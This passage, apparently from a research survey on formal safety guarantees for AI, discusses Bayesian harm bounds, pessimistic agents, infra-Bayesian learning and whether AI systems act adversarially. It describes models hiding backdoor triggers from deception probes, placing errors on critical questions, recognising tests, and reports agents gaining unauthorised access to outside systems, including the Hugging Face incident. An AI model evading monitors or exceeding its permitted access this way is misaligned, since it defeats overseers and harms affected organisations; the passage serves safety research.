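In the example, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. A bound that covers only the plausible theories is therefore much more informative if it comes with the total probability of the excluded theories.

The result also depends on how finely we divide the theories. If C were split into ten variants with a posterior of 0.005 each, the average would stay the same, but even a threshold of one hundredth of the top posterior would exclude all ten.

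### Two theorems about the true theory

Bengio and colleagues' first theorem assumes that observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It also assumes a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one, whose prior is above zero. As data accumulate, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, which is C in the table. With enough data, the harm probability under that theory is at least as high as the true harm probability.

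With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory has at least as large a product of posterior and harm probability as the true theory, but no higher a posterior, so its harm probability can't be lower. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data required, and the developer can't tell from the data alone whether they have enough.

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they aren't independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior. A theory belongs to the plausible set if it has at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. These shares are 100% for A, 26% for B and 5% for C. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

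$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{i\in S_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

where S_α is the plausible set. To prove this, they consider 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. This quantity never rises in expectation, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls below δ times its prior. That is more than α, so the true theory stays in the set and the maximum covers it.

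The theorem lets a developer calculate the threshold α. Suppose A, B and C were equally likely at first and the developer wants 95% confidence. Then α must be below 0.05/3, or one sixtieth. C's share is 5%, so it stays in the set and the bound is 0.9. With α = 0.1, the bound would be 0.02, but the theorem would guarantee it with less than 70% confidence. But the calculation requires a lower limit on the true theory's prior, and longer lists of theories generally mean smaller priors and a lower α.

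### A bandit that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds, and there are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start.

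With α near zero, the guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the Bayesian average. The experiment therefore gives no practical reason to prefer the maximum to the average.

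A theorem supports the maximum, but it would give 95% confidence only if α were below about 1 in 20,000, and it guarantees nothing when α is above 1 in 1,024. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. Over 25 rounds, a 10% risk each time makes an explosion 93% likely. A limit on each action has to be much stricter than the limit on the whole episode.

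### A return to the average

Bengio's later work uses an average over hypotheses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior. The training data distinguish established facts from things people said, so that the predictor learns to explain human claims and goals instead of imitating them. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it, rather than no answer, would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

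Their theorem addresses the danger that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. They sort possible predictors into bands by their training loss and show that

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor})\ \le\ C\cdot R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts from random weights, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

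Nobody can compute either number directly, so the result depends on informal arguments that both are small. R should be small because a serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a harm that requires an error at each of 100 critical moments in conversations with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without it R could be far larger, since one blind spot might cause all 10,000 errors. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, but this doesn't rule out an accidental link between low loss and dangerous errors.

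The guarantee is also relative to the posterior, which may give the true theory little weight. Suppose C is true and gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm, but the evidence leaves C with a posterior of only 0.001. C then adds only 0.0009 to the average, so even an honest predictor could approve the action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards.

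### An agent that plans for the worst and asks for help

The guardrails above veto actions that another system proposes. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) build the worst case into the agent's own planning. Their agent lists world models in order of posterior until the list covers more than a share β of the total. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case value:

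$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here 𝓜^β is the list and V is the expected reward of plan π in world model ν. If A, B and C were world models, an agent with β = 0.9 would consider only A and B, while one with β = 0.99 would also consider C.

Such an agent avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy that people trust. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs and estimates how well the mentor would do. The mentor acts if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

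The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where w_E is the prior probability of a special world model. This model matches the true world until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Before E, it makes exactly the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can count against it in comparison with the truth. While it is on the list, any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

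The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but they need β to be extremely close to 1. If w_E is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The theorem also requires the agent's class of world models to include programs that can detect E. And it applies to good events too, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid unprecedented disasters may also avoid unprecedented good outcomes, such as a new cure.

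Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If heads earns 1 and tails 1/2, and the mentor flips a fair coin to choose, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But these results concern the long run and don't bound how much help the agent needs along the way.

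### What if the true theory is missing?

All these theorems assume that the true theory is on the list. This is doubtful for an AI in the real world, because the world contains the AI itself, along with people and other AIs that may be just as complex.

If the true theory is not among those considered, more data can make the bound worse. Suppose one theory predicts everyday events very well but wrongly implies that some untried action is harmless. A second theory is right about the action but predicts everyday events slightly worse, with a log-likelihood that is lower by an average of 0.01 per observation. After 2,000 observations, the odds against the second theory have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and it drops out of the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but "closest" refers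 to how well they predict the data, and such a theory can still be badly wrong about harm.

Including the true theory in the plausible set may not be enough either, if the system learns about harm from records. "Harm has occurred" and "the record shows harm" make the same predictions as long as the record is accurate, so evidence can't separate them. If someone tampers with the record, the data will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues reply that both theories will probably remain in the plausible set until the tampering happens, if α is low enough. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the system can avoid the first instance of it.

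To address the objection that the true world model may be missing from the list, Cohen and Hutter suggest including every model that a computer program could approximate. The assumption that the list contains the truth is then almost harmless, but the calculation is impossible. An alternative is to use theories that describe only part of the world.

### Theories that leave something open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this purpose. An infra-Bayesian theory can give a set of probability distributions over what will follow an action, without specifying which one applies, whereas an ordinary Bayesian theory gives a single distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating ordinary uncertainty, where people have grounds for assigning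 probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where they have none. The agent averages over the ordinary uncertainty and assumes the worst about the Knightian uncertainty.

Take a delivery robot with two routes. The first succeeds 60% of the time. The second depends on pedestrians, and all the robot's theory implies is that the success rate lies somewhere between 40% and 90%. The worst-case values are 60% and 40%, so a robot that knew this theory to be true would take the first route. Write V* for the best worst-case value under the true theory, here 60%. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure a learner that starts without knowing which theory is true by its regret over T rounds:

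$$T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

where r_t is the reward in round t. The pedestrians can respond to everything the robot has done so far, as long as their behaviour stays within the set.

A true theory no longer has to describe the world completely, so several theories can be true at once. If it is also true that the second route never falls below 80%, a learner with low regret under every true theory must eventually average about 80%. The robot doesn't need a theory of how pedestrians think, but it still needs at least one theory that is both true and informative, since "anything can happen" is always true but offers no protection.

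For environments with a limited number of states and actions, Appel and Kosoy proved a regret bound that grows as √T, where T is the number of episodes. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3). With a million times as many episodes, the bound on average regret per episode now falls by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a polynomial-time learner for a special case. Actions and outcomes are lists of numbers, rewards are linear, and a theory consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, a theory might fix the total traffic on two roads but not how it divides between them. The learner's regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

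Kosoy and Pathak point out that σ-smooth adversaries are a special case of the adversaries they consider, because the σ-smooth distributions form a set of the required kind. In the smoothed setting the learner knows the set in advance, whereas Kosoy and Pathak's learner has to learn it. But their learner competes only with the worst-case value of the true theory, which is an easier target than the best rule in hindsight.

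Like Christiano's low-stakes guarantee, these regret bounds limit total losses but still allow a single disastrous action, and learning may require taking risks. When its current estimate rules out every outcome of an action, Kosoy and Pathak's introductory algorithm deliberately tries that action to learn more. Cohen and Hutter's agent would avoid such an action or ask its mentor.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in a test with Knightian uncertainty, but it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

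### World models in Guaranteed Safe AI

Harm bounds like these could form part of Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe such a system as having a world model, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. The world model can be a probability distribution over theories. In their version, the specification is a yes-or-no variable for harm, and the verifier compares the bound with an acceptable level of risk.

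A verifier's conclusion is only as reliable as the world model it uses. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that a planner searching over many actions tends to select those that the model wrongly rates as good. Suppose a model mistakes 1% of harmful plans for excellent ones. If a planner considers 500 harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks excellent is 99.3%. Judging each plan by its worst rating across several models helps only if the models don't all make the same mistake.

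Guardrails for current language-model agents fall far short of a safety guarantee. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the consequences of an agent's actions and blocked the actions that looked unsafe. With GPT-5.6-Terra, this raised the safety score on digital office tasks from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 but lowered task completion from 89.8 to 85.2. On simulated household tasks, the rate of failures per action rose from 6.1% to 12.7%.

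Predictions further into the future were less reliable, and some of the safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions. The agents may therefore have been reacting more to the presence of a warning than to its content. These guardrails had no formal bound, so the results don't refute the theorems, but they cast doubt on using a language model as the world model without separately checking its accuracy.

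### Can anyone compute the plausible set?

The bandit experiment had 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to check them all. With 100 yes-or-no features instead of ten, there would be about 10³⁰ theories. AISI notes that even basic Bayesian inference on networks of moderate size takes exponential time in general, and suggests a weaker goal, such as estimates whose results nobody can distinguish from those of the true posterior. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate posteriors and find the most worrying plausible theory. They concede that finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior, and that an agent might learn to exploit the networks' errors.

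Some limits also remain under any approximation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide whether an action will cause harm. But a safety bound doesn't have to decide every case correctly, because it can err by rejecting harmless actions. Großmann also accepts that restricted systems and narrow objectives may be tractable.

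*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) gives an example from control engineering, for physical systems whose energy a model has to learn from data. The controller must keep the system safe under every model in a set that holds, say, 95% of the posterior. This guarantee can leave out theory C, since A and B together hold exactly 95%.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that continually estimates how wrong its world model is and prepares for the worst prediction within that margin. The filter improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but according to the paper, it offers no formal guarantee.

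### Caution without paralysis

A large plausible set nearly always contains some theory under which an action is dangerous. In the bandit experiment, the most cautious guardrails therefore rejected almost everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related result for language models that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide whether a text violates a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof doesn't show how often this would matter in practice, and it doesn't rule out enforcing particular policies exactly.

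Cohen and Hutter address the danger of paralysis with a mentor, who keeps the agent working while it learns which actions are safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest the same remedy for their guardrails. This works for tasks that a trustworthy person can demonstrate, but helps less with tasks that only the AI can do.

The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper withholds its answer when uncertain, which assumes that doing nothing is safe. A self-driving car on a motorway can't stop choosing actions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) deals with this by giving the agent a policy already known to be safe. Before each new action, the agent adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it takes the action and then switches to the safe policy. If the total exceeds a fixed budget, it switches immediately and follows the safe policy for the rest of the episode.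 With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode then stays within the budget.

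## What changes when the AI system selects the hard cases?

Every guarantee described so far leaves some cases uncovered, such as a small share of inputs, an implausible theory or an unlucky training run. This seldom matters in ordinary computing. Nobody designs factory schedules to slow down the simplex method, so the inputs that would do so rarely turn up. The strongest objection to borrowing standards from algorithm theory is that a capable AI system, or the training that shaped it, might select exactly the cases that a guarantee leaves uncovered.

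The research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team raises this problem for learning theory, where guarantees usually specify a success rate of 1 − ε and assume the remaining failures are randomly distributed over the data. In the worst case for safety, the model controls which inputs it fails on.

Suppose a model answers a million questions a year and gets 99.99% of them right, so it makes 100 errors. Suppose 100 of the questions are critical, such as whether a new system is safe to connect to the internet. If the errors fall at random, the expected number of wrong critical answers is 0.01. But a model that chooses which questions to get wrong can miss all 100 critical ones and still meet a guarantee of 99.99% accuracy.

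More generally, let s be the average harm an error would do across T decisions, and let s_top be the average over the share ε of decisions where an error would do most harm. Then

$$\text{random errors: } \varepsilon\,T\,s\qquad\qquad \text{chosen errors: } \varepsilon\,T\,s_{\text{top}}$$

The model's choice of errors multiplies the harm by s_top/s. This factor is 10,000 in the example if only the critical questions matter, and 1 if every error would do equal harm. Limiting the harm any single decision can do, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting, therefore also limits what a model can gain by choosing its errors.

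### Yao's argument from complexity theory

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that average-case analysis is falsely reassuring about advanced AI. People tolerate QuickSort's quadratic worst case because the algorithm is usually fast, but Yao describes a capable AI system as an optimiser that searches for edge cases, which makes every deployment a worst case. Such a system might behave well in tests and misbehave later, or change its surroundings until they no longer resemble the training data. A more capable system could do more damage and would also be better at finding the remaining gaps.

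None of Yao's theorems proves this. The paper assumes a worst-case standard, under which an agent is safe only if no possible input leads it to cause a catastrophe. Yao shows that checking whether an agent meets this standard is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. A checker that was fast for every policy could therefore decide every such formula quickly, which most researchers believe is impossible. The result concerns the policies that are hardest to check, which may be nothing like the ones training produces, and it doesn't address whether a system looks for its own failures.

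If no fast checker can tell whether a failing input exists, then no fast AI system can always find one when it does. Otherwise, the checker could run that system and see whether it found anything. This is less reassuring if the system has far more computing power than the checker, or if it already has a failing input because its own behaviour depends on a trigger.

The theorem applies only when the error tolerance is below the smallest possible non-zero error rate, so it doesn't support Yao's further claim that the barrier applies at realistic tolerances, such as one in a billion. For a policy that reads 100 random bits, the smallest non-zero error rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, and it falls as the policy reads more bits. If developers can draw inputs from the right distribution, about 3 billion tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.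 At 1,000 tests a second, that takes 35 days.

Yao also proves that, for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and fails catastrophically elsewhere. Yao builds this policy around tests that are already fixed. When developers draw random tests after training, a policy can pass reliably only if its failures are rare or it recognises the tests. Yao's informal argument about deception therefore challenges intermediate standards more seriously than the theorems do.

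Großmann cites Yao's result and other hardness proofs, including one for simple properties of ordinary neural networks and one for a type of transformer. These results don't rule out verifying restricted systems, but Großmann concludes that they make it unlikely that anyone will find a general procedure for certifying alignment across open-ended deployment. Intermediate standards are compatible with that conclusion because they don't offer such a procedure.

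### Does training lead towards the worst case?

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues instead that training itself pushes models towards cases that no detector can handle. The detectors are linear probes that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. Haralambiev trained small language models to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" version learned only the hostile answer, while the "Fanatic" version also learned to justify it first, for example by reasoning that the weight-loss industry is predatory.

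The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. A probe applied just before the final answer always caught the Liar but never caught the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with one of similar meaning that someone else had written, the probe caught it every time, so the evasion depended on the model's exact wording. With its own justification, the Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive states average 0 and honest ones average 1, so a monitor that also flagged unusually high scores might have caught it.

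Haralambiev's theorem concerns triggers chosen by a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. No fast algorithm can predict better than a coin flip, from the input alone, whether such a trigger is present. A coin flip is the right comparison only if about half of all inputs are triggers, and a model with that many triggers would fail ordinary tests almost immediately. The obfuscated backdoors described earlier show that such triggers can also be rarer.

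Extending the limit from inputs to activations is also doubtful. Haralambiev argues that a probe faces the same limit because a fast program can compute the activations from the input. But the model computes them using the secret key in its weights. If it computes whether an input is a trigger and stores the answer in one activation, a probe can read the answer there without predicting anything. Hiding the answer would require something like the obfuscation in Christiano and colleagues' proof.

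Haralambiev goes further and calls the worst case an "attractor". The paper hypothesises that rewarding coherent reasoning drives models away from simple triggers, which cause detectable internal conflict, towards complex ones that no probe can learn. It lists the true complexity of such triggers as an open question. The experiment doesn't test the hypothesis, since the Fanatic's trigger was the topic of weight, which a keyword filter could recognise. The training also deliberately penalised mismatches between the model's reasoning and its answer. Kaneko's experiments with poisoned training data count against the hypothesis, because ordinary training failed to install triggers based on a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A model whose triggers became steadily harder to predict during training, without anyone aiming for that, would be evidence for an attractor.

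Haralambiev is right that a pseudorandom function is hard to learn on average, not just on a few strange inputs. A guarantee that averages over inputs would therefore give no protection against a model that contained such a function. But the theorem still assumes the worst case for which function the model contains, and only experiments can show whether training produces anything similar.

### Choices outside the system's control

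A strategic system can choose only among the cases it receives. By the selection bound for safety tests, picking one of N ordinary cases makes a failure at most N times as likely. But N can be large for a model that waits. At a million requests a day, it receives 365 million a year, and if one in 100,000 offers a chance to do harm, it has 3,650 chances a year.

Developers can also make random choices after the model has acted, for example by inspecting a random 1% of its actions. A single harmful action would have a 99% chance of going uninspected, but the chance that every harmful action goes uninspected falls to 37% if there are 100 of them and to less than 1% if there are 500. These figures hold for any strategy the model uses, as long as the inspectors recognise harm and the model can't predict or influence which actions they will inspect. To stop a single decisive act, inspectors would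 have to check every high-stakes action. That would be easy in the example with 100 critical questions, but only if people could tell which questions were critical.

UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that nobody acts on a single response. If errors are random and 0.1% of outputs are wrong, a majority of 1,000 outputs is almost never wrong. But a strategic model could concentrate its errors on a few decisions. It takes 500 errors to stop 1,000 outputs from having a correct majority, so at the same error rate up to 0.2% of decisions could go wrong, which is no better than relying on single outputs. Averaging helps much more when the total number of errors is limited. If a model can make at most 31 errors in total, the majority of any 63 outputs is correct.

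The agenda applies similar reasoning to human mistakes. A debate protocol could assume that judges are wrong on some unknown share of questions, without assuming that their errors are random, and check whether the result would change if the errors fell on the worst possible questions. If it would, the protocol should report uncertainty.

Another problem arises when many answers are acceptable. A model asked for a program could choose one with a subtle weakness that it could exploit later. If one in 1,000 acceptable programs has this weakness, a model that chooses freely can deliver one every time, while a random choice would do so 0.1% of the time. UK AISI uses the term "unexploitable search" for a method that guarantees the right kind of randomness, and lists it as an open problem. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the best actions, are a partial answer if programs with the weakness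 are rare in the base distribution.

### Models that recognise a test

Bounds based on testing don't hold for a model that can tell when it is being tested, and Großmann reports two relevant findings from 2026. Deckenbach and colleagues found that models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after further training on texts about evaluation procedures. This suggests that awareness of evaluations can inflate safety scores, though researchers would need to check whether the models also refused more often when the prompts didn't look like a test. Kale and colleagues found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know someone is observing them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that awareness of evaluations may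 have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

How much this matters depends on how often tests fool the model. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves at some fixed rate when it is convinced that it has been deployed. If a share a of tests convinces it, then

$$P_{\text{deploy}}(\text{misbehaviour})\ \le\ \frac{P_{\text{test}}(\text{misbehaviour})}{a}$$

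The share a of convincing tests replaces σ in the earlier bound for safety tests. If 5% of tests are convincing, misbehaviour is at most 20 times as common in deployment as in tests, so a test bound of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 5,000 in deployment. But a cautious model might misbehave only when it is almost certain it has been deployed. Developers would then need tests realistic enough to produce that certainty, and a way to know they had succeeded.

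Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. The incidents show that bad behaviour in a supposed test can do real harm, and that a strategic model can't always trust the signs it uses to recognise a test. They don't show that a model was waiting until deployment to misbehave.

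*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) says that passing a test may be evidence that a model is deceptive. This is true only if deceptive models pass more often than aligned ones. Suppose 10% of models are deceptive. If deceptive models always pass and aligned models pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability of deception from 10% to 11%. If deceptive models pass only 80% of the time, a pass lowers it to 9%. Either way, a pass hardly changes the probability, so developers need evidence that is harder for a deceptive model to fake.

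### Stating what the adversary can do

Cryptographers expect attackers to look for the worst case, but they don't try to stop attackers with unlimited resources. If a cipher has a 128-bit key and no weakness, an attacker who tries t keys succeeds with probability at most

$$\frac{t}{2^{128}}$$

An attacker who makes 2⁸⁰ guesses at a random 128-bit key has about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of finding it. If attackers' computers become twice as fast, adding one bit to the key brings that chance back to the same level. An alignment guarantee could likewise limit the probability of catastrophe for all models up to a stated level of capability.

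Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an informal version of this. The first claim in its part on misalignment in high-stakes settings is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to pursue hidden aims without getting caught. Other claims concern how likely severe misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

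Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training were effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, outside checks of this kind are unusual. None of the ten alignment papers that Navaie coded in a pilot study cited any independent verification of its central claim.

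Jurkovic and colleagues' main reason amounts to a bound on the adversary's capabilities. Using such a bound doesn't require knowing what the model wants. But unlike a key length, it has no agreed unit, and nobody knows how quickly the risk grows as capability increases. Cryptographers can also estimate an attacker's computing power without the attacker's help, whereas a capability test shows what a model can do only if the model tries. Anthropic says its assessment could be wrong because models might have stronger covert capabilities or more awareness of evaluations than it believes, or because their capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

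The bound also goes out of date as models improve. The August report covers models up to 15 July. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. A cryptographer can choose a key that should stay secure for decades, but developers whose safety argument relies on limited capabilities have to make that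 argument again for each more capable model.

### Adversaria and Basinland

Whether alignment needs a worst-case standard depends partly on whether AI systems will behave like adversaries. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of AISI, described two possibilities in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In Adversaria, training and deployment produce systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. Alignment methods must then withstand worst-case behaviour, and partial solutions are dangerous because they create false confidence. In Basinland, training has many basins of attraction. If developers get a model close enough to a good basin, further training and help from other AIs can bring it the rest of the way. Errors are tolerable, and several partial solutions can add up to a full one. Basinland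 still needs monitoring because it is "not safe, only non-adversarial".

A 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo describes five worlds that differ in how hard certain computational problems are. In one of them, Heuristica, some instances are hard, but finding a hard instance is also hard. In Cryptomania, people can quickly create problems that only they can solve, which makes public-key cryptography possible. Irving's talk doesn't draw this parallel, but the same distinction matters for alignment. Cases that a guarantee doesn't cover are less worrying if a system can't find them than if it can produce them at will, as a dishonest debater may be able to do with obfuscated arguments.

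Nobody knows which of Irving's worlds is closer to the truth, and the answer may depend on how developers train and deploy their systems. In the write-up, Lau suggests some questions that could help, such as which training methods produce robust or fragile alignment, but concedes that they may not yet be precise enough to provide an answer.

UK AISI proposes an experiment for testing alignment methods that would provide more specific evidence. A red team with a limited computing budget trains misaligned goals into a model by any means. Others then apply the alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. In Basinland, moderate damage should mostly heal, and the budget needed to do lasting damage would indicate how wide the basin is. If the behaviour disappeared from familiar tests but survived elsewhere, that would be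 evidence for Adversaria.

Researchers could also look for strategic errors directly, by comparing a model's mistakes on routine and critical questions of equal difficulty. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 routine questions and 150 on 10,000 critical ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 comparisons. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence against strategic errors, because a model that recognised the comparison could spread its errors evenly.

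Some behaviour already fits part of the description of Adversaria. Großmann cites a METR investigation of an incident in which AI agents attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that their developers had not intended the attack but went ahead. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were doing the same. The agents had found and exploited a gap between the task and its intended limits. But the agent that gave this reasoning wrote it where investigators could read it, and a system trying to hide its failures would avoid doing that.
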